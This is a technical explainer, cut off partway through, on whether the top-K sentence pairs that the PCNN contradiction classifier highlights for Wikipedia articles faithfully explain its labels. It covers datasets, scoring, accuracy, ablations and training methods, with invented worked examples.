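# Top-K sentence pairs as explanations of document classifiers, and whether they are faithful

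## Document labels, contradictory sentences and the explanation a reader is shown

A document classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", to a whole text. Some classifiers also return a highlight, the text shown to a reader as the reason for the label. When the label is "self-contradictory", the natural highlight is a pair of sentences that cannot both be true.

*WikiContradiction* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from English Wikipedia. An old version of the article on Tyler Acord, an American record producer, opened by giving his birthplace as Lakewood, Washington. A later sentence gave it as Renton, Washington, with the same date of birth, September 12, 1990. At least one of the sentences is wrong. The contradiction is obvious when the two are side by side, but in the article they were separated by other text.

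The Pairwise Contradiction Neural Network (PCNN), which Hsu and colleagues built for such articles, scores pairs of sentences for contradiction and computes the article's label from the highest-scoring pairs. The researchers present those pairs as an explanation of the label. Judging that claim requires knowing what the labels are, where the model's criterion for contradiction comes from, and roughly how the model works.

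### Labels for whole documents

"Self-contradictory" is a document-level label. Hsu and colleagues apply it to an article that contains at least two sentences whose meanings, or the facts they refer to, conflict. An article of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 sentence pairs, so an article of 100 sentences has 4,950. A positive label means that at least one of these pairs conflicts, but it doesn't identify which. A negative label is a much stronger claim, because it means that none of them do.

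Finding the pair of sentences behind a label takes work. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), in *WikiContradict*, started from articles that Wikipedia's editors had already flagged as inconsistent, often with a comment on the problem. Checking each flag, extracting the two conflicting passages and writing a question about them still took about half an hour. Some conflicts are implicit. In one of their examples, a passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania*, while another gives only the 1,959 people aboard and the 1,195 dead, so a reader has to subtract to see the conflict.

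### Natural language inference

The standard training data for detecting contradictions comes from natural language inference, the task of judging how the meaning of one sentence, the premise, relates to that of another, the hypothesis. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) uses three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. If the premise is true, the hypothesis must also be true in an entailment, must be false in a contradiction, and may be either in a neutral pair.

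Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released the first large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. It has 570,152 pairs, and about 2,500 crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote one caption that was definitely true of it, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true example, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

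The couch example depends on the assumption that both captions describe the same dogs at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific Ocean and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but are neutral if there were two boats. Neither policy works well as a general rule. Only sweeping universal statements could contradict each other if sentences were not assumed to share an event, while a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would contradict one about someone having a sandwich for lunch if they were. Photo captions largely avoid the problem because a worker naturally takes both captions to describe a single scene.

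The sentences in an encyclopedia article do not all describe the same scene. Two different birthplaces for Acord are easy to recognize as a contradiction because a person is born only once, but an article on shipwrecks can mention wrecks in two oceans and be consistent.

Captions are also short and concrete, and seldom involve time, belief or possibility. To widen the range, Williams and colleagues used much the same procedure to collect the 433,000 pairs of the Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI), but took their premises from ten genres. These include telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction, but not encyclopedia articles.

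In both corpora, workers wrote every contradiction on request. Contradictions in Wikipedia arise by accident, for instance when an editor updates one paragraph and overlooks another. *eTracer* (2026) provides some evidence that this difference matters. It describes a model that was fine-tuned (trained further) on constructed contradictions and then tested on 24 pairs that annotators had come across in real source documents. The model got one pair right, an accuracy of 0.04. The sample is tiny, and half of the conflicts required combining several sentences, so a model that scores isolated pairs was unlikely to get those right. But it also got at most one right among the 12 where a single pair of sentences was enough.

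### Sentence embeddings and attention

Neural networks compute with numbers, so each sentence is first converted into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length (128 in PCNN). Embeddings are computed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. PCNN gets its embeddings from Sentence-BERT, which Reimers and Gurevych (2019) derived from the language model BERT.

The change was meant to save computing time. BERT compares two sentences by processing them together, so every pair needs a separate run. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours on a graphics processor of the time. Sentence-BERT encodes each sentence once, on its own, and compares the embeddings, which cuts the time to about five seconds. Reimers and Gurevych trained it on SNLI and MNLI. They passed both sentences of a pair through the same network to get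 two embeddings, u and v, joined these with the number-by-number difference |u − v|, and adjusted the network so that a simple formula applied to the result gave the right label as often as possible.

Encoding each sentence without access to the other is faster but can reduce accuracy. When tested against human ratings of how similar pairs of arguments were, on topics absent from the training data, Sentence-BERT's rank correlation was about 7 points lower than BERT's. Reimers and Gurevych attribute this to BERT's ability to compare two sentences word by word. The difference is some cause for concern here, since a contradiction can depend on one word, as it does with Lakewood and Renton.

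Sentences with similar embeddings can still contradict each other. The two Acord sentences concern the same man, event and date, so an embedding built to capture similarity would probably place them close together. A contradiction detector therefore needs a further trained step that turns the two embeddings into a contradiction score, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the sentences conflict.

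Attention combines several vectors (lists of numbers, such as embeddings) into one, using weights that the network computes afresh for each input. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) applied it to translation. At each step of the output, the network computed a weight for every part of the source sentence and then took the weighted sum. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which Hsu and colleagues cite for the attention layer in PCNN, describes a more general method. The network measures how well one vector, the query, matches each of several others, the keys. It converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average a set of vectors called values. If three sentence pairs get weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the pair with 0.7 dominates the average. Training adjusts how the network calculates these weights in whatever way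 helps it get the final label right.

### The WikiContradiction dataset

Wikipedia's editors mark problems in an article by inserting templates, which are ready-made notices. The "self-contradictory" template appears at the top of the affected article or section. Hsu and colleagues searched all versions of English Wikipedia's articles up to March 2020 and found 2,321 articles that had carried it. For 1,105 of these, they also found a later version without the template. They used the tagged version as a positive example and the later one as a negative example, and discarded the other 1,216 articles. This gave them 2,210 texts, half with each label.

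Taking both examples from the same article stops a classifier from using topic to tell them apart. If the positives were mostly about Byzantine clergy and the negatives about football clubs, a classifier could do well on topic alone. Wong, Redi and Saez-Trumper (2021) make this point in *Wiki-Reliability* about a larger dataset that they built by the same method for ten templates. They also note that an article without a template may still have the problem, since an expert editor may never have checked it. They therefore prefer negatives from which an editor has removed the template to articles that never had one. Hsu and colleagues kept both versions of an article together in either the training set or the test set, so that no test article had a near-copy in the training data.

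The dataset labels whole articles and does not mark which sentences contradict each other. Comparing the two versions of an article would narrow the search, since a repair must lie somewhere in the differences, but editors may have changed much else as well. A model trained on this dataset therefore has to learn about sentence pairs in these articles from the article labels alone.

The reliability of the labels depends on precision, the share of tagged articles that really contradict themselves, and recall, the share of self-contradictory articles that are tagged. Hsu and colleagues expect good precision because using the template takes some knowledge of Wikipedia, and 87% of the users who added it had made more than 1,000 edits. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the users' experience rather than a check of the tags.

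Hou and colleagues checked 261 inconsistency tags and found only 130 valid. Their sample is not quite comparable to WikiContradiction. It mixed three kinds of tag, including one for conflicts between different articles, and it came from tags still in place in February 2024, when editors had presumably dealt with many of the obvious cases. WikiContradiction keeps only articles whose tag somebody later removed, and its precision may well be higher. Still, only about half the tags in the sample were valid, so the taggers' experience alone is not enough to show that WikiContradiction's labels are accurate.

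The removal of a tag does not prove that an editor fixed the problem, either. LitWiki's *Help:Maintenance template removal*, a copy of Wikipedia's help page, allows editors to remove a template after fixing the problem or after carefully deciding that the template does not apply. If an editor removed a mistaken tag, the dataset has a positive example with no contradiction in it.

People can also disagree about what counts as a contradiction. The second example in *WikiContradiction* is the article on Jacqueline Kennedy's pink Chanel suit. According to one sentence, experts have long questioned whether the suit was a genuine Chanel or a good copy. According to another, a number of sources thought it was more than likely a copy. A reader could accept both. Hsu and colleagues concede that such judgments are subjective and that the effect on the labels is unknown.

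Recall is almost certainly low. Expert editors have not reviewed every article, and the template appears on less than 1% of them. In *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, Bayer reports on a 2025 study that used CLAIRE, an LLM-based search tool, to check 700 random facts from English Wikipedia. The researchers confirmed by hand that 23 of them (3.3%) conflicted with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, and they regard this figure as a lower bound. It doesn't measure how many tags are missing, because it includes conflicts between articles, which the self-contradictory template does not cover. But experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time when they used the tool, which suggests that editors miss many on their own. Some of the 1,105 negative examples probably contain unnoticed contradictions.

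### Who uses a highlighted pair

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, distinguish three uses of a highlight: advice, debugging and dispute.

An editor repairing Wikipedia wants advice on what to fix. Given the two sentences about Acord, the editor can check the sources for the right town and correct the wrong one without first searching the article for the conflict. If the sentences do conflict, the highlight is useful to the editor however the model chose them, even if it based the label on something else.

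When a label is wrong, a developer looking for errors in the model needs to know whether it selected the wrong sentences or misclassified the right ones, because the two faults need different fixes. If the highlighted sentences played no part in the label, the developer will look for the fault in the wrong component.

People are likely to dispute a label when it has consequences, such as when a moderator rejects a contributor's article as self-contradictory. The contributor can object that the two highlighted sentences do not conflict, or that the model failed to account for another sentence that reconciles them. Both objections assume that the label was based on the highlighted pair. If it was not, the contributor may win the argument about the pair without addressing the actual basis for the label.

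The developer and the contributor need faithfulness, meaning that the explanation accurately represents how the model reached its output, but the editor can often manage without it. Hsu and colleagues write that PCNN's highlighted pairs "can reasonably explain the prediction results". The Acord pair would persuade almost anyone that the article contradicts itself, but it would be just as persuasive if the model had computed the label from other features of the text. Its persuasiveness therefore doesn't show that it is the reason for the label.

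## How a top-K pair model reaches its verdict

PCNN labels an article in four steps. It encodes the sentences, scores pairs of them for contradiction, keeps the K pairs with the highest scores, and computes the label from those pairs. The third step is top-K selection, and Hsu and colleagues set K to 10. The first three steps make up the selector, the part of a model that chooses which text the predictor receives. The last step is the predictor, which computes the label from that text.

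### Scoring a pair of sentences

Call the Sentence-BERT embeddings of two sentences sᵢ and sⱼ. PCNN multiplies both by the same matrix Wₜ, a grid of numbers that it learns in training:

tᵢ = Wₜsᵢ and tⱼ = Wₜsⱼ

It then joins the two results end to end with their absolute difference, taken number by number. This gives one vector for the pair:

cᵢⱼ = [tᵢ, tⱼ, |tᵢ − tⱼ|]

Another learned matrix, Wᵣ, reduces the pair vector to two numbers, one for "contradiction" and one for "no contradiction". The softmax function turns these into two positive numbers that add up to 1:

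pᵢⱼ = softmax(Wᵣcᵢⱼ)

The number for "contradiction" is the contradiction score. Suppose the two outputs before softmax are 1.5 for "contradiction" and −0.8 for the other label. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to each of these powers, which gives 4.48 and 0.45, and divides each result by their sum. The contradiction score is 4.48/4.93, or about 0.91. Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT with almost the same formula, but without the matrix Wₜ and with three outputs, one for each label in natural language inference.

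The score depends on each sentence individually as well as on how the two compare. Wᵣ gives each part of the pair vector its own weights, so the gap between the two outputs is the sum of a term computed from tᵢ alone, one from tⱼ alone and one from the difference. A sentence with a large term of its own can raise the score of many pairs, whatever the other sentence is about. A sentence containing "disputed" or "supposedly" might have this effect if such words tended to accompany contradictions in the training data.

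The difference term is less useful when a contradiction depends on a small detail, as many do. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) sorted the inconsistencies they found by type. Numerical discrepancies made up 54.7%, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date or year. If two sentences are identical except that one says 1911 and the other 1912, |tᵢ − tⱼ| will probably be close to zero in every dimension, as it is for two sentences that agree. Unless training has taught the encoder to represent neighboring years differently, the model has little information with which to score the pair as a contradiction.

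### Which pairs get a score

PCNN scores two sentences together only if they are in the same paragraph. By the formula n(n − 1)/2, an article of 40 sentences in eight paragraphs of five has 40 × 39/2 = 780 pairs. Each paragraph has 5 × 4/2 = 10 pairs, so PCNN scores 80 and leaves 700, or 90%, without a score. An article of this length is realistic. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 37.5 sentences for the 891 documents of ContraDoc, a collection of consistent and inconsistent texts.

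The proportion of pairs that span two paragraphs grows with the length of the article. An article with 80 sentences in 16 five-sentence paragraphs has 3,160 pairs, of which 160 are within a paragraph. Doubling the article's length roughly quadruples the total number of pairs but only doubles the number within paragraphs.

Hsu and colleagues give two reasons for the rule. One is that sentences in the same paragraph tend to share a topic. This is partly convincing, because two sentences can contradict each other only if they concern the same thing, and sentences in the same paragraph are more likely to do so. The rule would help with the two sinking boats, for example, if each wreck had its own paragraph.

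The other reason is computation time, since a popular article can have hundreds of sentences. Scoring 80 pairs instead of 780 doesn't reduce the time proportionally here, because Sentence-BERT encodes each of the 40 sentences once in either case. When Reimers and Gurevych searched 10,000 sentences, comparing the embeddings took about 0.01 seconds. PCNN does more computation per pair, and training repeats it many times, but scoring 780 pairs is not a large computation. The number of pairs matters much more for a model that processes both sentences together. At the speed Reimers and Gurevych report for BERT, roughly 5 milliseconds a pair, 780 pairs would take 3.7 seconds and 80 pairs would take 0.4 seconds.

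Under this rule, PCNN misses every contradiction between paragraphs. Encyclopedia articles are particularly prone to these because their introductions repeat facts that later sections give in full. A biography usually states the birthplace in its first sentence and again in a section on early life. If the two sentences about Tyler Acord had been in different paragraphs, PCNN would not have compared Lakewood with Renton. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the model can miss contradictions in long articles for this reason.

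When an article's only contradiction is between sentences in different paragraphs, PCNN may still correctly label the article "self-contradictory". But it can only select pairs from within a paragraph, so it cannot highlight the two sentences that contradict each other.

Filtering pairs by meaning rather than position can also narrow the search. *Privacy Washing* (2026), which looks for contradictions in companies' privacy policies, drops pairs of statements that are too dissimilar. Such a filter can keep two related sentences however far apart they are.

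### From ten pairs to one probability

PCNN ranks the scored pairs of the whole article and passes on the pair vectors of the top ten. It does not pass on their scores. A self-attention layer then combines the ten vectors into one. Writing cₖ for the vector of the k-th selected pair, the formula is

a = (α₁wₛc₁ + α₂wₛc₂ + … + α_K wₛc_K)/K

Here wₛ is another set of learned numbers, and αₖ is the attention weight of the k-th pair. The layer computes the weights by transforming the pair vectors in two ways, taking dot products of the results (multiplying them number by number and adding the products) and applying softmax. The result, a, is a vector of 64 numbers that represents the article. A small neural network with one hidden layer reduces this vector to a single number, and a sigmoid function converts that number into a probability that the article contradicts itself.

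The contradiction score determines whether a pair gets into the top ten, but it isn't used directly after that. The model computes the attention weights from the pair vectors, and the formula doesn't require the weights to follow the ranking, so the pair with the highest score could get the smallest weight.

### A five-sentence article

An invented article about a bridge, all in one paragraph, is short enough to follow through every step:

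- s1: The Wend Bridge opened in 1931.
- s2: It carries cars between the two halves of the town.
- s3: The builders needed four years to finish it.
- s4: Construction began in 1934.
- s5: Cars may not cross it on Sundays.

Five sentences make ten pairs. With K at 10 the model would keep them all, so let K be 2. Suppose the pairs get these scores:

| Pair | Contradiction score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
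| s1, s4 | 0.91 | Yes |
| s2, s5 | 0.64 | Yes |
| s3, s4 | 0.55 | No |
| s2, s3 | 0.31 | No |
| The other six pairs | Below 0.31 | No |

The first pair is a real contradiction, because a bridge cannot open three years before construction starts. The second only looks like one, because a bridge that carries cars can be closed to them on Sundays. The predictor receives only the vectors for these two pairs. Suppose the attention weights are 0.4 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, and the final probability is 0.83. The cut-off is 0.5, so the label is "self-contradictory".

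The full highlight shows the sentences about 1931 and 1934, followed by the sentences about cars. Hsu and colleagues show only the highest-scoring pair in their printed examples. Doing the same here would look more convincing, but it would leave out the sentences about cars, which are the pair with the larger weight.

The pair s3, s4 has no effect on the result. Its score could fall from 0.55 to 0.01 without changing the probability. But if its score rose to 0.65, the pair would replace s2, s5, and half of the predictor's input would change.

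Some contradictions don't appear in any pair of sentences. Suppose s1 gave the bridge's opening year as 1936, while two other sentences said that work began in 1934 and that it took four years. Any two of these sentences could be true together, but not all three. A pair model also can't detect a conflict inside a single sentence, because it only compares sentences with each other.

### Selection from a consistent article

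Now suppose an editor corrects s4 to "Construction began in 1927". The article is now consistent, because four years of work from 1927 lead to an opening in 1931. Suppose also that the score of s1, s4 falls to 0.12 and that of s3, s4 to 0.20. Pairs without s4 keep their scores, because each score depends only on the two sentences in the pair. The model still has to keep two pairs, and the top two are now s2, s5 at 0.64 and s2, s3 at 0.31. The highlight would set "It carries cars between the two halves of the town" beside "The builders needed four years to finish it".

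Top-K selection always returns K pairs if the article has that many. It ranks pairs against the others in the same article and has no minimum score, so a selected pair need not be contradictory. Only the predictor can reject the whole set, by giving the article a low probability of contradiction. If it fails to do so for a consistent article, the reader gets a wrong label with K pairs that appear to support it.

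Other models can return an empty highlight. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson et al., 2020) presents a detector for conversations in which a speaker contradicts something they said earlier. The detector pairs the speaker's last message with each of their previous ones and uses the highest pair score as the conversation's score. The evidence is every pair that scores above a chosen threshold, which may be many pairs or none. The link between evidence and verdict is also much simpler than in PCNN, since one identifiable pair sets the score.

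Applied to the bridge article with a threshold of 0.7, this rule would return only the pair s1, s4 before the correction and nothing after it. With a threshold of 0.5, it would still flag the corrected article because of the Sunday closure. So a threshold helps only if it is set correctly, and the scores themselves are a poor guide to where to set it. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, describe a model that compares a claim with each sentence of a document and answers "neutral" if no sentence scores above 0.5 for entailment or contradiction. They warn that such scores are not calibrated probabilities, especially on text unlike the training data, so a score of 0.9 need not mean that nine in ten such pairs are contradictions.

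In *Privacy Washing*, an inference model flagged pairs with a contradiction score of 0.5 or above, and further filters removed likely false alarms. Judges confirmed only 25 of the 263 remaining pairs, or 9.5%. A minimum score would have let PCNN return fewer than ten pairs, but these results suggest that many of those pairs could still have been harmless.

### Accuracy

Hsu and colleagues trained PCNN on 80% of their articles and tested it on the rest, with equal numbers of contradictory and consistent articles. They report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). PCNN scored 0.63, and random guessing scored 0.50. The best of the other models, a hierarchical attention network (HAN), scored 0.61. HAN builds a vector for the whole document without comparing pairs of sentences. PCNN labeled 63% of the test articles correctly, and HAN labeled 58% correctly.

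PCNN's lead over HAN is small, and the figures are not very stable. When Hsu and colleagues trained on 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the articles, PCNN led by 2.4, 7.1, 1.8 and 2.5 points of F1. Their tables also give different figures for the same balanced test. PCNN's recall is 0.629 in one and 0.639 in another, and BERT's precision is 0.531 in one and 0.507 in the other. They averaged over ten random samples but don't report how much the results varied between samples. PCNN led in every comparison, so it was probably the better model, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

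Hsu and colleagues credit the lead to comparing sentences and concentrating on a few suspicious pairs. They suggest BERT did worse because it treats all sentences alike. BERT may instead have done worse because its input was cut short. As Schuster and colleagues point out, models of this type typically accept about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the usual practice is to cut off the rest. If that happened here, BERT did not receive the second sentence of many contradictions.

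A balanced test is also much easier than real use, where most articles are consistent. Hsu and colleagues therefore ran another test in which one article in ten was contradictory. PCNN's recall held up at 0.62, but its precision fell to 0.14. At these rates, in a collection of 1,000 articles with 100 contradictory ones, the model would flag about 438 articles, of which about 62 would be contradictory and 376 consistent. If the labels are accurate, no pair highlighted in the consistent articles is a real contradiction, so about six highlights in seven are misleading, whether or not they reflect the model's reasoning. If only one article in a hundred were contradictory, the same error rates would reduce precision to about 1.5%.

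The final probability also did little to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. On average, 65% of the ten articles to which PCNN gave the highest probabilities were contradictory, hardly more than its overall precision of 63% on balanced data.

These results are from 2021, and later work on Wikipedia uses large language models. CLAIRE, built by Semnani and colleagues, checks one fact at a time, so it doesn't need to enumerate sentence pairs. It was the best automated system in their 2025 tests, with an AUROC of 75.1%. This means it gave a random inconsistent fact a higher inconsistency score than a random consistent one about three times in four. This figure can't be compared with PCNN's 0.63 because the tasks are too different.

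### What the selection contributes

Hsu and colleagues tested which parts of PCNN mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time (ablation). They plotted the results without printing the values, so only the order of the effects is clear.

Removing the pair comparison reduced performance the most. This version simply joined the two sentence embeddings, without scoring contradiction. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the model captures conflicts by comparing sentences. But the model also uses the comparison scores to rank pairs, and Hsu and colleagues do not explain how this version chose its ten pairs without them. The drop may come from worse pair vectors, worse selection or both.

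Another version skipped the selection and fed all the pairs to the attention layer. It did worse than the full model, which discards most pairs. Attention can learn to give the harmless pairs small weights, but softmax never makes a weight exactly zero, and dozens of small weights add up.

That is stronger evidence for passing on few pairs than for PCNN's choice of which pairs to pass on. Hsu and colleagues did not include a version with ten randomly picked pairs, which would have tested that choice directly by keeping the number of pairs the same and removing only the ranking.

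Replacing the attention layer with simple joining of the selected vectors made little difference, so how the model combines the pairs seems to matter less than how it represents them. Dropping the paragraph rule did not hurt performance, but Hsu and colleagues kept it because it saves computing time.

Hsu and colleagues report no clear improvement from dropping the same-paragraph rule, which is odd if PCNN works by finding contradictions. In the 40-sentence article, dropping the rule raises the number of available pairs from 80 to 780 and lets the model consider every contradiction between paragraphs. Perhaps most contradictions in their articles lie within a paragraph, or the 700 extra pairs produce enough false alarms to cancel the gain. The label may also depend largely on something other than the contradiction, such as a style of writing common in articles that attract the tag. The ablation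 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Hsu and colleagues also tried K values of 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and performance was best at around 10 to 20. They reason that a very small K misses some of the evidence, while a large one includes pairs that don't conflict. The second point is easy to accept, because in the 40-sentence article K = 50 would keep more than half of the 80 scored pairs.

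PCNN performed poorly at K = 1 and K = 5 and needed ten or more pairs. One contradictory pair is enough to make an article self-contradictory, so if the contradiction score reliably ranked that pair first, a single pair should nearly suffice, although a higher K would still give the model more to work with in articles with several contradictions. The poor results suggest that the real contradiction often ranked lower, behind pairs like the one about cars on Sundays. Alternatively, the additional pairs may have helped by giving the predictor a broader sample of the article's text, whether or not they conflicted. In either case, when an article has only one contradictory pair, at least nine of the ten pairs that determine its label at K = 10 are not contradictory.

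## What the contradiction score is trained to measure

In the bridge article, the pair with the impossible dates scored 0.91 and the pair about cars scored 0.64. The dates may still have had very little influence on the article's label, because the scores don't measure how much each pair influenced it.

PCNN selects the top K pairs by contradiction score, then computes an attention weight for each. Each selected pair also has an effect on the verdict, which is the amount it raises or lowers the final probability. Hsu and colleagues do not distinguish between these three quantities. They define the task as producing a label and a list of pairs ranked by contradiction score, with the "most explainable" pair at the top, but they also describe the attention weight as an estimate of each pair's contribution. Neither the score nor the weight has to match the pair's effect.

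### Score, weight and effect

PCNN's output network has a hidden layer, which makes the effect of a single pair hard to isolate. Assume a simpler, linear output layer instead. It multiplies each number in the article vector by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total to the sigmoid function. Since the article vector is a sum over the selected pairs, the total splits into one amount per pair. Suppose the amounts for the bridge article are these:

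| Pair | Contradiction score | Attention weight | Amount added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s4 (dates) | 0.91 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| s2, s5 (cars) | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

With a constant of 0.29, the total is 1.59, which the sigmoid turns into the same probability as before, 0.83. Removing the 0.2 from the dates would lower the probability only to 0.80, while removing the 1.1 from the cars would lower it to 0.62. The article contradicts itself about the dates, and the model labels it correctly, but mainly because of the two sentences about the cars, which are compatible. A reader who saw only the top-scoring pair would see a real contradiction but misunderstand why the model gave its label.

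The attention weights rank the pairs correctly here but understate the difference between them. The weight for the cars is 1.5 times the weight for the dates, while the amount is 5.5 times as large. Each amount is the attention weight times the value the output layer computes from the pair vector, divided by K. That value is 1.0 for the dates and about 3.7 for the cars. It can also be negative. If it were −1.0 for the dates, they would lower the probability of a contradiction, even though their score would still be 0.91 and their weight 0.4.

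The numbers are invented, but they are consistent with PCNN's equations, because the score pᵢⱼ does not appear in the formula for the article vector. Halving every score would leave the ranking, the selected pairs and the label unchanged. The real model's hidden layer adds a complication, because it makes the effect of one pair depend on which other pairs the model selected.

### How the score can drift

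Hsu and colleagues first train the scoring step on SNLI and MNLI to distinguish "contradiction" from everything else. At that point the score has a clear meaning, because it estimates whether a crowd worker would have written one sentence as a definitely false counterpart to the other. They then train the model on Wikipedia articles, which are labeled only as a whole.

This second stage uses gradient descent. For each weight in the network, the training program calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error in the article's label changes as the weight changes. The program then adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces the error.

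The scoring weights Wᵣ affect the label only by determining which pairs pass. In the bridge article, the lowest-scoring pair that passed had a score of 0.64, and the highest-scoring pair left out had 0.55. A tiny change to Wᵣ might move these scores by a thousandth, but the same pairs would pass and the error would not change, so the gradient is zero. A change large enough to swap the two pairs would make the error jump, and a jump has no usable gradient either. Training on label errors therefore never corrects Wᵣ, however often selecting harmless pairs leads to wrong labels.

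Training does change the pair vectors, because the model uses them both to compute the scores and to build the article vector. The error reaches the matrix Wₜ and the Sentence-BERT encoder through the article vector, and training adjusts both to improve the prediction. The unchanged Wᵣ then computes scores from the changed vectors.

A modest change can reorder the pairs. Before softmax, the gap between the outputs for "contradiction" and "no contradiction" was 2.3 for the dates and about 0.58 for the cars, which scored 0.64. If training shifts the vectors so that the first gap shrinks by 1 and the second grows by 1, the scores become 0.79 and 0.83. The cars now rank first, although the sentences are the same and nothing in the second stage tested whether either pair conflicts.

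Drift could improve the scores if real contradictions help predict the label, because training may then make their vectors more distinctive. The drift may also be slight, since Hsu and colleagues trained on only 1,768 articles with a low learning rate. Retesting the finished scorer on the SNLI test pairs would show how well it still recognizes contradictions there, but they report no such test.

This account is based on PCNN's published equations, not its code. Hsu and colleagues describe the contradiction network as trained end to end, but the equations support this only for Wₜ, not for Wᵣ. The code could differ, for example by multiplying each selected pair vector by its score, in which case the error would also reach Wᵣ.

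### Training the selector

REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, replaces the fixed top K with a random draw. The selector turns its scores into probabilities and draws a set of pairs S, and the predictor computes a label from them. Training then adjusts the selector in the direction R∇log P(S), where P(S) is the probability of drawing S and R is a reward for a good prediction. This makes sets that led to good predictions more likely. The gradient doesn't have to pass through the selection, because P(S) changes smoothly with the scores.

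*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) traces this design for text to a 2016 model by Lei and colleagues, which selected words, and describes that model's training as slow and unstable. The training signal can be so weak that the rules meant to keep highlights short and continuous outweigh it, and the selector chooses every word or none. Sentence pairs would have a similar problem, because a draw of ten pairs gets a single reward, which would credit nine harmless pairs along with the one real contradiction.

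Other methods smooth the selection. Perturbed top-K adds random noise to the scores many times, selects the top K each time and averages the selections. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, the pair about cars would make the top two in about 74% of draws, and the pair s3, s4, which scored 0.55, in about 26%. If the score of s3, s4 rose to 0.56, its share would rise to about 29%. Small changes in the score now cause small changes in the predictor's input, so there is a gradient. Relaxed top-K also provides a gradient, but it uses a smooth formula to compute fractional selections instead of adding noise. With both methods, the predictor trains on a blend that includes pairs a reader would never see. Switching to a hard selection after training removes those pairs, but it gives the predictor a kind of input it did not train on.

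The selector can also have its own training objective. *ReaMIL* (2026), which classifies microscope slides of tissue, leaves the encoder fixed and trains a small selection component on top of it. The objective rewards selections where the kept parts of the slide are enough for the diagnosis and the discarded parts are not, and it limits how much the component may keep.

For PCNN, the simplest way to do this would be to freeze the encoder and the scoring weights after training on SNLI and MNLI, then train only the predictor on Wikipedia. The score would keep its original meaning, but that meaning may not suit Wikipedia well. Schuster and colleagues altered one sentence in the introductions of English Wikipedia articles and tried to find it by comparing each article with versions in other languages. Their inference model, SENTLI, ranked the altered sentence first in 68% of 824 cases. A version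 trained only on MNLI did so in 35%, and random ranking in 17%. One of SENTLI's five training sets contains Wikipedia edits of the same type as the alterations, which gave it an advantage. A frozen PCNN scorer, trained only on SNLI and MNLI, would probably perform closer to the MNLI-only version.

Brinner and Zarrieß avoid discrete selection during training. Their model classifies the full text and also gives each word a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it indicates a given label. It then classifies two altered copies of the text, one with the low-value words faded out and one with the high-value words faded out. Training adjusts the values so that the first copy still gets the right label and the second does not. Every step is smooth, so the gradient reaches the values directly. The classifier itself learns only from unaltered texts, so the values adapt to the classifier.

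This also avoids the known risk that a selector trained on labels will learn to encode the label in its choice of text. But the label now depends on the full text, so the highlight is accurate only to the extent that training succeeded. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), by the same researchers, drops the trained selector. It takes an already trained classifier and uses gradient descent to search for the best set of values for each text separately.

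### A document as a bag of pairs

PCNN's task is a case of multiple-instance learning, in which each training example is a bag of instances with one label for the whole bag. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, state the usual assumption. Every instance has a label of its own, which is unknown during training, and the bag is positive if at least one instance is:

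Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₘ)

Here the bag is an article and the instances are its m sentence pairs. The standard setting treats instances as independent, but pairs can share a sentence, and four of the ten pairs in the bridge article contain s4. The setting also fits imperfectly when a contradiction takes three sentences, because the bag is then positive even though no single pair is.

Some multiple-instance models score each instance and combine the scores. Others combine the instances' vectors and classify the result. Ilse and colleagues expect the second approach to label bags of instances better, but it doesn't score individual instances. PCNN computes its label from combined vectors but displays pairs ranked by their individual scores. Whether a pair's displayed score equals its contribution to the label depends on the pooling rule, which combines the instances.

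**Maximum pooling** uses the highest pair score as the document's score, as the conversation detector of Nie and colleagues does. The bridge article gets 0.91, entirely from the pair about dates. The main weakness, described in *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020), is that a single negative instance with a high score, such as the pair about cars in the corrected article, can make the whole bag a false positive. Learning is also difficult because only the top pair in each article passes a gradient back.

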